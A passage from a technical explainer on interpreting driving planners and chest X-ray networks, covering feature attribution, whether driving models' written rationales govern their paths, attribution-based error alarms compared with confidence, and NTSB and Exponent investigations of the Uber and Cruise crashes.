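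$E$ and $D$ are learned, and $\text{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Because each path can use only a few features, training tends to produce features that each represent one recognisable thing, but this isn't guaranteed. For GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard chose a version with 256 features, of which 64 can be active at once, and it preserved 99.5% of the variation in $x$.

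The investigation then goes as follows.

1. Find the recorded scenes that activate a feature most strongly, and group features that tend to be active together. One group responded to vehicles ahead and another to intersections and lane markings.
2. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the chosen path's score among the features.
3. Continue the calculation from a single feature back to the camera images, which gives a heatmap for that feature alone.
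4. Measure how each feature affects each safety score.
5. Suppress features that seem to cause errors, and test the planner again.

Dividing the score among features can separate what the planner detected from what affected its choice. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but its attribution for the chosen path was negative. The planner had detected a possible left turn, which counted against going straight. A heatmap of the markings alone would not have shown this negative effect.

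The fourth step starts with a quick estimate. If $f_h$ is safety score $h$ and $\bar{z}_i$ is the average value of feature $i$ over the dataset, the estimated effect is

$$\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$$

The attribution estimates each feature's effect on the score by multiplying the gradient by the feature's difference from a baseline. The researchers then take the features with the largest estimates, replace each with its average, and measure how much the score actually changes. Testing every feature this way would be too slow, so they use the attribution to choose which ones to test.

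### A car ahead, a traffic light and an unused camera

The features for a car ahead affected all of GTRS's scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think this comes from the training data, in which a close vehicle ahead often means an intersection or a queue at a light. The car ahead is a spurious cue for the traffic-light score, though usually a useful one. It would fail when the car GTRS is driving is first to arrive at a red light. An engineer could test this by erasing the vehicle ahead from scenes with a red light and checking whether the score for driving on changes.

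The same features also had a much stronger influence on the collision scores of candidate paths likely to hit the car ahead, as they should.

In iPad, removing the rear camera changed no feature activations, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. If a car using iPad changes lanes into the path of a faster car coming from behind, a heatmap of the rear image will be blank. The blank map correctly shows that the planner does not use the camera, because it never needed to during training. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM have the same gap.

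Heatmaps of single features can also mislead. A feature may stand for weather or lighting, which has no particular location. In GTRS, the structure of the image network makes the centre of the heatmap bright whatever the feature represents. High safety scores are also hard to explain with a heatmap, because they mean that the planner predicts no violation. For example, GTRS gives its best traffic-light score to scenes without a traffic light, where there is nothing to highlight. Scenes with low scores are more useful to examine.

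### Suppressing suspect features

GTRS feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero and reran the benchmark. The overall driving score in the table combines strict checks, such as avoiding collisions, with measures such as progress and comfort.

| Measure (1 is best) | With autoencoder | Three features suppressed |
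|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Stays on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall. The fairest measure of the gain is the 0.069 improvement over that score, because part of the larger difference only makes up for the drop the autoencoder caused. A bigger autoencoder with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with nothing suppressed, so small changes to the planner's internal numbers can move the result by a few hundredths. The suppressed version still scored higher than 0.552.

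The planner also made 16% less progress, so it had become more cautious, and caution alone may explain much of the improvement. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such an effect in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, where they shortened another planner's paths according to how far the road ahead seemed to be free. This raised the planner's score by 3.7 points out of 100 on 344 scenes where it had originally failed. But using the correct scene's distances raised the score only 0.6 points more than using distances from other scenes, which is well within the margin of error, so stopping earlier seems to have helped whether or not there was a good reason to stop.

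A control for the GTRS result would be to suppress three other features with a similar influence on progress. If the score rose as much, the improvement would not be specific to feature 177. The experiment also does not identify which input misled the planner, because the researchers chose the feature for its effect on the scores rather than for what it responded to in the images. It does show that an engineer can change a planner's behaviour without retraining it, and it identifies three features she can trace back to the camera images.

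### Where written rationales come from

Some newer vision-language-action models for driving write a reason before they plan a path, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." Unlike a heatmap, this sentence names the object and what the car will do about it. But the sentence is another output of the network, and it can be wrong about how the network produced the path.

The training data is one reason to be careful with the model's rationales. To make the training rationales, Song and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4.1, the images, a list of the objects present and the path the human driver went on to take, and had it explain that path. Reviewers had to replace only 2 of about 5,000 rationales, so the texts were sensible, but each is a guess about a human driver's reasons. A network trained on them learns to write sensible reasons, but nothing in this training makes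 it base its planned path on them.

Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, explain driving decisions with a fixed list of 21 reasons instead of free text. Their network first chooses an action, then passes it to a second part that picks the reasons. They score a prediction as correct only if both the action and the reason match what human annotators chose. This measures plausibility. The network computes the reasons after the action, so they can't have caused it.

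*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its rationales from a planner that follows written rules. The planner records which rules and safety checks were active when it chose its path, and a program turns this record into text. These rationales are faithful to the planner, but the network that learns from them might still produce the same paths through a different process, so it needs testing too.

In some designs, the text can't affect the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the text and the path independently, from the same visual features. An engineer should check the model's design for this before running experiments.

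### Testing whether the path depends on the text

The simplest test is whether the path matches what the text describes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that a faithful rationale has to pass this test but that passing proves little. A network could decide to turn left for some other reason and write "turn left" because it has already decided. For the rationale to be faithful, changing the text to "turn right" would also have to make the car turn right.

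Manalu, Wazir and colleagues made that kind of change in four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They kept the images fixed, edited the model's rationale and let it plan again. Any edit can disturb a network slightly, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it. The table gives the average remaining shift in the path, in metres, for three of the models on the same set of real driving events. The last row shows the shift when they blanked the cameras instead.

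| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision to say something else | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Removing the text moved AutoVLA's path more than changing the text's meaning did, so the model apparently needs some text but makes little use of its content. Changing the meaning did affect Alpamayo-1.5, but never more than a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. For the fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

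A car that responds little to the text may still be driving well. If the text falsely describes the road as clear and the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text. But then the text doesn't determine the car's path, so an investigator can't rely on it to explain a crash.

Song and colleagues got a similar result with their own model. Replacing its written decision with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the open-loop score only from 92.6 to 92.4. They also reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a move from the left looked like a move from the right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote a correct argument for going one way, based on the images, but then followed the false history and planned a path going the other way.

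In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's rationales with contradictory ones, and the model's path didn't change. This seems to conflict with the table, but they tested only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 events and repeated each run three times. The larger test is better evidence, and it indicates that the text has some effect on the model.

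### Testing whether the text names the right objects

An engineer can also remove from the image the object that the rationale mentions. Manalu and colleagues did this for 425 combinations of model and scene, using an image editor that removes an object along with its shadows and reflections. They checked the masks by hand and discarded edits that left traces of the object. The models then wrote new rationales and planned new paths.

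The new rationales no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the models weren't inventing what they described. But the paths didn't always change to match the rationales. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

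Even without any edits, the text and the path don't always match. When a rationale mentioned going left or right, AutoVLA's path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its rationale in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The test may be too strict for small movements, because a car that nudges right within its lane on a road that bends left will still end up to the left. The comparison is worth repeating with movement measured relative to the lane.

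AutoVLA shows why agreement between a driving model's text and its path isn't enough reason to trust the text. On the dataset where its path matched its stated direction 93% of the time, inserting a decision from another scene moved the path only about a centimetre more than inserting a paraphrase did. The text and the path agree mainly because both come from the same scene.

Chembu and colleagues tested whether models can identify which objects in a driving scene matter. They classed each object as affecting the car's behaviour, able to affect it soon (such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb), or merely visible (such as a parked van). The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of their questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at predicting the car's path. This comparison between models can't show whether any one of them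 uses its own reasoning, but it does mean that a hospital-style demonstration of sensible answers would be poor evidence of safe driving.

Training can make rationales more consistent. Foutter and colleagues reviewed 200 scenes and found that training Alpamayo to plan better paths often improved the path without improving the rationale. They then rewarded a model for rationales that matched the scene, followed logically from one step to the next and agreed with the path. On artificial scenes with rare hazards, this model responded to changes in the scene 1.6 times as much as a leading model. That response is better evidence than the reward, which measures only consistency.

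### Using stated facts to veto a path

Jain and colleagues avoid the question of whether the planner uses the text by using a simple program to check the planner's paths against it. A vision-language model lists facts, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The planner proposes 32 paths without seeing the list. The program then removes any path that conflicts with a fact, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light, and the planner chooses from those left. Whenever the program changes the car's path, engineers can look up which fact caused the change.

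On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. The researchers also ran a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same scenes without consulting any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may not have helped. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the check scored 3.6 points higher than the equivalent control, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.6.

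The likely obstacle is inaccurate facts. The check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40% of them. The vision-language model also missed about a third of the red lights in real images. An engineer can review every path that the check rejected, but a red light missing from the list doesn't trigger a rejection, so she has to find those cases some other way.

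## Using attributions as an automatic error warning

Doctors and drivers don't have time to study every attribution heatmap, but a computer can process them all. It can reduce each one to a number, such as the share of the attribution that falls outside the chest in a chest scan, and raise an alarm when that number is unusual. A radiologist then reads the scan again, or the car slows down and alerts the driver to take over.

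To set up such an alarm, an engineer computes the number for many ordinary cases to learn its normal range, then picks a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerably rare. The system computes the number for each new case and warns someone when the number crosses the threshold.

A network's confidence can trigger the same kind of alarm with almost no extra computation, because a classifier already produces a confidence score. An attribution alarm is therefore worth adding only if it catches errors that a confidence alarm misses. Suppose a network makes more mistakes on blurred X-rays, and its heatmaps for those X-rays look odd. The heatmaps then predict errors, but they add nothing to a confidence alarm if the network is also less confident on blurred X-rays.

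Confidence can't flag an error the network is confident about. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied signals that might catch such errors. Many of these signals measure something that confidence already reflects, so they add nothing when combined with it. The one that helped is a distance measure, not an attribution. It measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of other images in the same class, after removing the main patterns of variation.

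### Early alarms for steering networks

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) trains a second network to predict PilotNet's steering errors from its saliency maps. The paper counts an error of more than five degrees as unsafe. On gentle curves, the second network caught 42% of unsafe errors, compared with 18% for a similar network that was given the camera images instead. On the sharpest turns, both caught 68%. These rates are hard to judge because the paper does not report false alarms, and a network that raised an alarm on every frame would catch every error. The paper also does not compare the maps with a measure of PilotNet's own uncertainty.

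In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tested a method of the same name in a driving simulator. The method needs no examples of failure. It computes a SmoothGrad map for each camera frame and reduces it to a score in one of three ways: the map's average brightness, its change since the last frame, or how badly a network trained on maps from ordinary driving reconstructs it. In the paper's formula for change, increases and decreases cancel out, so the score would be zero if the bright area moved from the road to the sky without getting brighter or dimmer overall.

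Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of more than 350 simulated failures, as much as three seconds ahead. They compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an alarm triggered only by unfamiliar camera images. In its original test, reported in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with a 1% false alarm rate in ordinary driving.

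Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) later made the comparison with uncertainty in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained an ensemble of several copies of a steering network, each from different random starting weights, and raised an alarm when the copies disagreed about the steering angle. The table gives averages over three sets of simulated drives and warning times of one to three seconds.

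| Alarm | What it measures | Failures predicted | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | Change in the heatmap | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | Unfamiliar camera images | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | Disagreement about steering | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | Disagreement about steering | 94% | 96% |

ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles. Two of the three researchers had helped to build ThirdEye, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

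ThirdEye did do better than SelfOracle when the weather was ordinary and the fault lay in the steering network. It predicted 95% of these failures, while SelfOracle predicted only 57%, presumably because the camera images looked normal. The ensembles did about as well as ThirdEye on these drives, with far fewer false alarms. However, Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for the ensembles and run them on drives from earlier experiments. The disagreement between these new networks is not quite the same as the confidence of the network that was steering.

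### Chest X-rays at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether attributions improve on confidence alone as an error warning. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each a "yes" or "no" for one finding on one X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the "yes" decisions were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

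Their statistic, anatomical enrichment, measures how strongly an attribution concentrates on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. An attribution spread evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently.

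The baseline detector estimated confidence by combining the distance of the score from the threshold with how much the score changed when the researchers flipped the X-ray left to right. They fitted this detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and then applied it unchanged to the other half and to the other hospitals. The table shows how well each measure separated correct "yes" reports from wrong ones, as an AUROC.

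| Network | Site | Distance from threshold | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

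Adding enrichment never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011. Model confidence was not a strong warning of errors either, but it was better than enrichment in every case.

Enrichment did poorly because wrong reports usually had sensible maps. For the convolutional network, the median $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong reports. As the toy model shows, a map that marks the chest drain can have the same enrichment as one that marks the lung edge, because the drain also lies inside the chest. Enrichment can therefore detect when a network relies on a marker in the corner of the image, but not when it misreads something in the chest.

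Adding enrichment made the convolutional network's detector worse in Hanoi. The detector had been fitted on NIH data, where reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so it treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, reports with more concentrated maps were less likely to be wrong. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM. When the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi's labels, it treated concentration as a sign that a report was correct, but the improvement of 0.009 was within the margin of error.

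Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Infiltration, a vague shadow in the lung, had some of the least concentrated maps. The convolutional network reported it 195 times in Hanoi, but only 58 X-rays showed it, so at least 70% of those reports were wrong. A low $E$ could therefore predict errors by picking out reports of infiltration. Within single findings, enrichment was little better than chance at both the NIH and Hanoi, with median AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.53.

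An alarm on "yes" reports also could not have caught the threshold failure at Stanford, where the convolutional network output "no" for 120 of the 121 X-rays with edema. The researchers found that enrichment could help detect missed findings at Stanford, raising the AUROC by 0.03 for one network and 0.05 for the other, but only after they refitted the detector on Stanford's labels. They think a hospital should use such labels to reset its thresholds instead.

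Enrichment may be useful for monitoring a whole hospital. For collapsed lungs, the convolutional network's median $E$ was 1.51 at the NIH, 1.32 at Stanford and 1.26 in Hanoi. Staff could use a sudden change of this size to detect that something about the images is different, but not to determine whether the network has become less accurate.

The study tested only one statistic, so another might work better. Chapagai and colleagues mention disagreement between attribution methods as a candidate. They did not test the attribution methods designed for transformers.

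### Heatmaps of polyps

*The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for polyps, small growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers ran four networks on 2,133 images of 376 polyps and measured how much of each Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the polyp. For every extra percentage point of the heatmap that fell on the polyp, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 1.3% to 3.9%, depending on the network.

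For the most accurate network, which was right 79.3% of the time, ten more percentage points on this measure would raise accuracy to about 81%, which is too small a difference to help much in judging a single image. The researchers also measured how much of the polyp the heatmap left uncovered. A larger uncovered area was associated with correct diagnoses in one network and wrong ones in another, so a hospital could not reuse an alarm based on uncovered area with a different product.

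Thijssen and colleagues did not compare the heatmaps with the networks' confidence. They suggest that a doctor who sees a heatmap mostly off the polyp could move the endoscope and take another picture. That takes only a few seconds, so even an unreliable warning might be worthwhile, but they did not test whether the second picture improves the diagnosis.

### Predicting collisions from six cameras

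In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for end-to-end driving models that plan a path from six cameras. They tested it on three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, using recordings from the public nuScenes dataset.

Their attribution method divides the six images into small regions and looks for the ones that matter most to the path. For any set of regions $S$, it runs the planner once with only $S$ visible and once with only $S$ hidden, and computes

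$$F(S) = -\lambda_1\,\|\hat{y}_{\text{only } S} - \hat{y}\| \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|\hat{y}_{\text{without } S} - \hat{y}\|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the path planned from the full images. The first term scores how sufficient $S$ is for the path, and the second how necessary it is. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

Because trying every set would take far too long, the method joins neighbouring regions into groups, adds whichever group raises $F$ the most, and repeats. It then ranks the small regions within each group in the same way. A region's attribution is the amount by which $F$ rose when the method added it. In deletion and insertion tests, these attributions were more faithful than RISE's on all three planners.

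Yang and colleagues suspected that a planner is more likely to fail when it relies on a very small part of its input, so they computed three measures of how concentrated its attributions were.

- Entropy measures how widely the attribution spreads over all six images. If $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 0 when one pixel has everything and largest when all pixels have equal shares.
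- Spatial variance is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each image.
- The cross-camera Gini coefficient measures how unequally the cameras share the attribution. It is 0 when all six have the same amount, 0.33 when the front camera has half and the others 10% each, and 0.83 when one camera has everything.

The researchers counted a collision whenever the planned path overlapped the labelled position of an obstacle. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted collisions, again measured by AUROC.

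| Information | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Spatial variance | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cross-camera Gini | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ten facts about the scene | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| All three and the ten facts | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The result held on scenes the researchers had not used for fitting, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78. With RISE maps, the AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.73, so more faithful attributions may give better error warnings.

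They also tried to pick out the 10% of cases in which the planned path was furthest from the human driver's. Flagging 10% of all cases found 40% to 42% of these, and flagging 20% found 61% to 64%. Flagging at random would have found 10% and 20%.

Computing the attributions took about 3 minutes per case for GenAD, 4 for BridgeAD and 21 for UniAD, which is too slow for a warning in a moving car. An engineer could still use the scores to decide which recordings to examine first.

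### Why the driving result looks better

Yang and colleagues did not compare their alarm with the planner's own confidence. The ten facts describe the car's speed and the surrounding traffic. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers excluded anything computed from the planned path, such as its length or curvature, because they considered it too close to the outcome they were predicting. That makes sense for testing whether attributions merely reflect a busy scene, but someone choosing an alarm would want the measure closest to the outcome. A program that checks whether the planned path crosses a detected object might predict these collisions better, in a fraction of a second.

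Even the comparison with simple facts only partly favours the attributions. For UniAD, the path error correlated more strongly with the car's speed (0.40) than with all three attribution statistics together (0.30). For GenAD, the ten facts together predicted collisions worse than speed alone (0.48 against 0.65), which suggests a problem with how the researchers combined them.

Without a confidence baseline, some of the X-ray results would have looked promising too. Enrichment reached 0.62 for the convolutional network in Hanoi, about the same as the Gini coefficient in the table above. Someone studying only that hospital could have presented this result as a useful warning.

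The alarms also differ in how closely their test data resembled the data used to fit them. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on held-out scenes from the same collection, recorded with the same cameras. The X-ray detector was tested on X-rays from another country, where the findings and errors occurred in different proportions.

Replaying recordings also makes the driving test easier to run but harder to interpret. The car in the recording follows the human driver's path whatever the planner proposes, and nobody brakes or swerves in response to the planner. A path that overlaps an obstacle might have been harmless because the planner could have corrected it half a second later. Small mistakes that build up over several seconds don't appear. Yang and colleagues warn against reading an AUROC of 0.77 as evidence that a planner is safe, and recommend testing in live simulation.

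Attributions might be more useful for driving because a planner that outputs a single path gives no measure of its confidence, whereas a classifier reports a probability with every answer. An attribution could supply that measure. Ensembles can too, and they did much better than ThirdEye at steering. But steering along a simulated track from one camera is much simpler than planning through traffic from six, so the comparison needs repeating on modern planners. Until then, the best-supported alarm for both X-rays and driving is one based on the network's confidence or on disagreement between networks.

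### Validating an alarm on your own site

A hospital that is considering an attribution alarm can test it on its own patients.

1. Collect recent cases and have radiologists establish the right answers without seeing the network's.
2. Use some of the cases to reset the network's thresholds, since this changes which reports are wrong.
3. Decide how many alarms the staff can handle.
4. On the remaining cases, compare a confidence alarm, an attribution alarm and a combination of the two, all set to give that number of alarms.
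5. Count the errors that each one catches and misses, in total and for each finding.
6. Repeat the test after any change of scanner, software or patients.

In the Hanoi data, for example, the convolutional network made 1,160 "yes" reports, of which 656 were wrong. Suppose the staff could reread half of the "yes" reports.

| Reports read again | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct reports read again |
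|---|---|---|---|
| 580 with the lowest confidence | 412 | 244 | 168 |
| 580 with the lowest enrichment | 364 | 292 | 216 |
| 580 at random | 328 | 328 | 252 |

Enrichment finds 36 more errors than random choice does, but confidence finds 84 more than random choice. None of the three methods would catch any of the 985 findings that the network missed, because those are all among the "no" reports and need a separate alarm.

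Enrichment might still be useful if it caught errors that low confidence did not flag. To find out, the hospital should compare using enrichment with rereading a few more low-confidence reports. Suppose another hospital has 1,000 "yes" reports, 200 of them wrong, and time to reread 300. The 200 least confident reports contain 85 errors, and the next 100 contain 25.

| Reports read again | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct reports read again |
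|---|---|---|---|
| 300 least confident | 110 | 90 | 190 |
| 200 least confident, and 100 others with unusual maps that reveal nothing new | 99 | 101 | 201 |
| 200 least confident, and 100 others with unusual maps that contain 35 errors | 120 | 80 | 180 |

Flagging unusual maps has to find more than 25 errors in 100 reports to be worth using, because confidence would have found 25. Even 35 would not be convincing in a sample this small. If none of those 35 errors were among the 25, a gap of at least 10 would occur by chance about one time in four. With five times as many reports and the same proportions, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

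A company testing an alarm for cars should count false alarms per hour of driving, because even a low percentage can mean too many for a driver to tolerate. In the comparison by Grewal and colleagues, ThirdEye's best setting allowed false alarms in 5% of ordinary driving, which is 180 an hour if the alarm checks once a second. The ensembles worked best with a limit of 0.1%, or about four an hour, which may still be too many for a driver who has to respond to each one. The company should run the test in a simulator where the car follows its own plans, and count only warnings that come early enough for the car to stop.

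## Explaining an accident after the event, and what regulators require

Investigators of a crash or a wrong diagnosis can only analyse what was recorded. The model's mistake is usually one of several failures that contributed to the harm.

### The steps of an investigation

1. Preserve the evidence before anyone updates the software. This means the exact input, the model version, the thresholds and other settings and, for a car, the map and a record of who was controlling it. A hospital should keep the image as the network received it, after resizing and other processing, as well as the original.
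2. Reproduce the decision by running the preserved model on the preserved input. If the output differs, find out why before explaining it.
3. Locate the stage that failed. In a car with separate modules, compare each module's output with what was on the road. In a hospital, check the threshold and the display as well as the network.
4. Propose the input responsible. The logs may be enough, but if the failing stage is a neural network, an attribution can narrow the search.
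5. Test the proposal by replay, changing only the suspected input and running control edits alongside.
6. Separate the model's error from the failures that let it cause harm, such as an inattentive driver or a missing second check.

The most detailed public examples are road crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, has published several.

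### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. Its software had separate stages for detecting objects, labelling them, predicting their paths and planning the car's own path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the logs.

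| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
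| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing. It could have used her movement to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would already have required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking violently for false alarms. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

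The logged speeds allow a rough check on which failure mattered most. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was a little under 50 metres away. It could have stopped in about 42 metres while braking within its own limits. A correct path prediction at that moment could therefore have prevented the collision, but only if braking began within about a third of a second.

Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. It told the NTSB that the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the result doesn't isolate the cause because the new version kept each object's history, no longer held back its braking in emergencies and included other changes. A better test would have been to run the same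 data through the old software, changed only to keep each object's history.

Neither NTSB report on the crash mentions an attribution method. The logs show that the label changed but not why. An attribution could have shown whether the "bicycle" label came from the bicycle's frame or from something else in the laser scan, which might have helped Uber improve the labelling. Knowing why the label changed was less important for explaining the crash, because a planner that discards an object's past movement whenever its label changes is dangerous whatever causes the change.

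*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It lists the contributing factors as Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. An investigation that examined only how the software labeled the pedestrian would have missed all of these factors.

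### San Francisco, 2023: a front impact recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause of the accident and released a redacted version of Exponent's report (Cruise, 2024). Exponent examined the car, interviewed engineers and went through the recorded data frame by frame. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

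The second movement had a clear explanation. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision detector relied on detected little more than the woman's raised leg, so the software located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a front impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it moved again.

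Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By its own account, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, so calling one the "root" cause is partly a matter of judgement. Exponent also ruled out unstable classification as a cause. The software had failed to classify the object consistently, as in Tempe, but after a collision it treated every unidentified object as a pedestrian, so the unstable label did not affect the decision to pull over.

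It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided contact if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in the lane. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Yet Exponent also concluded that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision, 2.9 seconds before it hit her. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the redactions make the reasoning difficult to check.

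Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, draws more critical conclusions from the same evidence. He points out that 4.8 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, it had predicted paths for her and the other vehicle that were consistent with a collision. The planner did not use these predictions because it checked only for conflicts with the car's own path. Koopman also argues that a car that has probably just hit someone should not move again without a person's approval.

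The published text of Exponent's report mentions no attribution method. Such a method would have added little to the explanation of the second movement, since the logs already connected the misplaced object to the wrong manoeuvre. It could have been more useful for the neural network that predicted how people and vehicles would move, because the logs record its prediction but not the reasons for it.

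Cruise supplied the data for the investigation and paid for it, and Exponent says it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm that reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Neither commissioned report covered Cruise's wider safety practices, so outsiders such as Koopman had to provide that part of the explanation.

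Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US vehicle safety regulator's closing summary, came out after Cruise had stopped operating. It repeats Cruise's claim without describing an independent test.

The case also shows why recordings should continue after the first impact. Within seconds of the collision, the car sent remote staff a three-second clip that showed only the collision itself. Cruise had the full video by the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators. Its representatives played or tried to play the video in those meetings without mentioning the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

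### Katy, 2026: a driver who overrode the software

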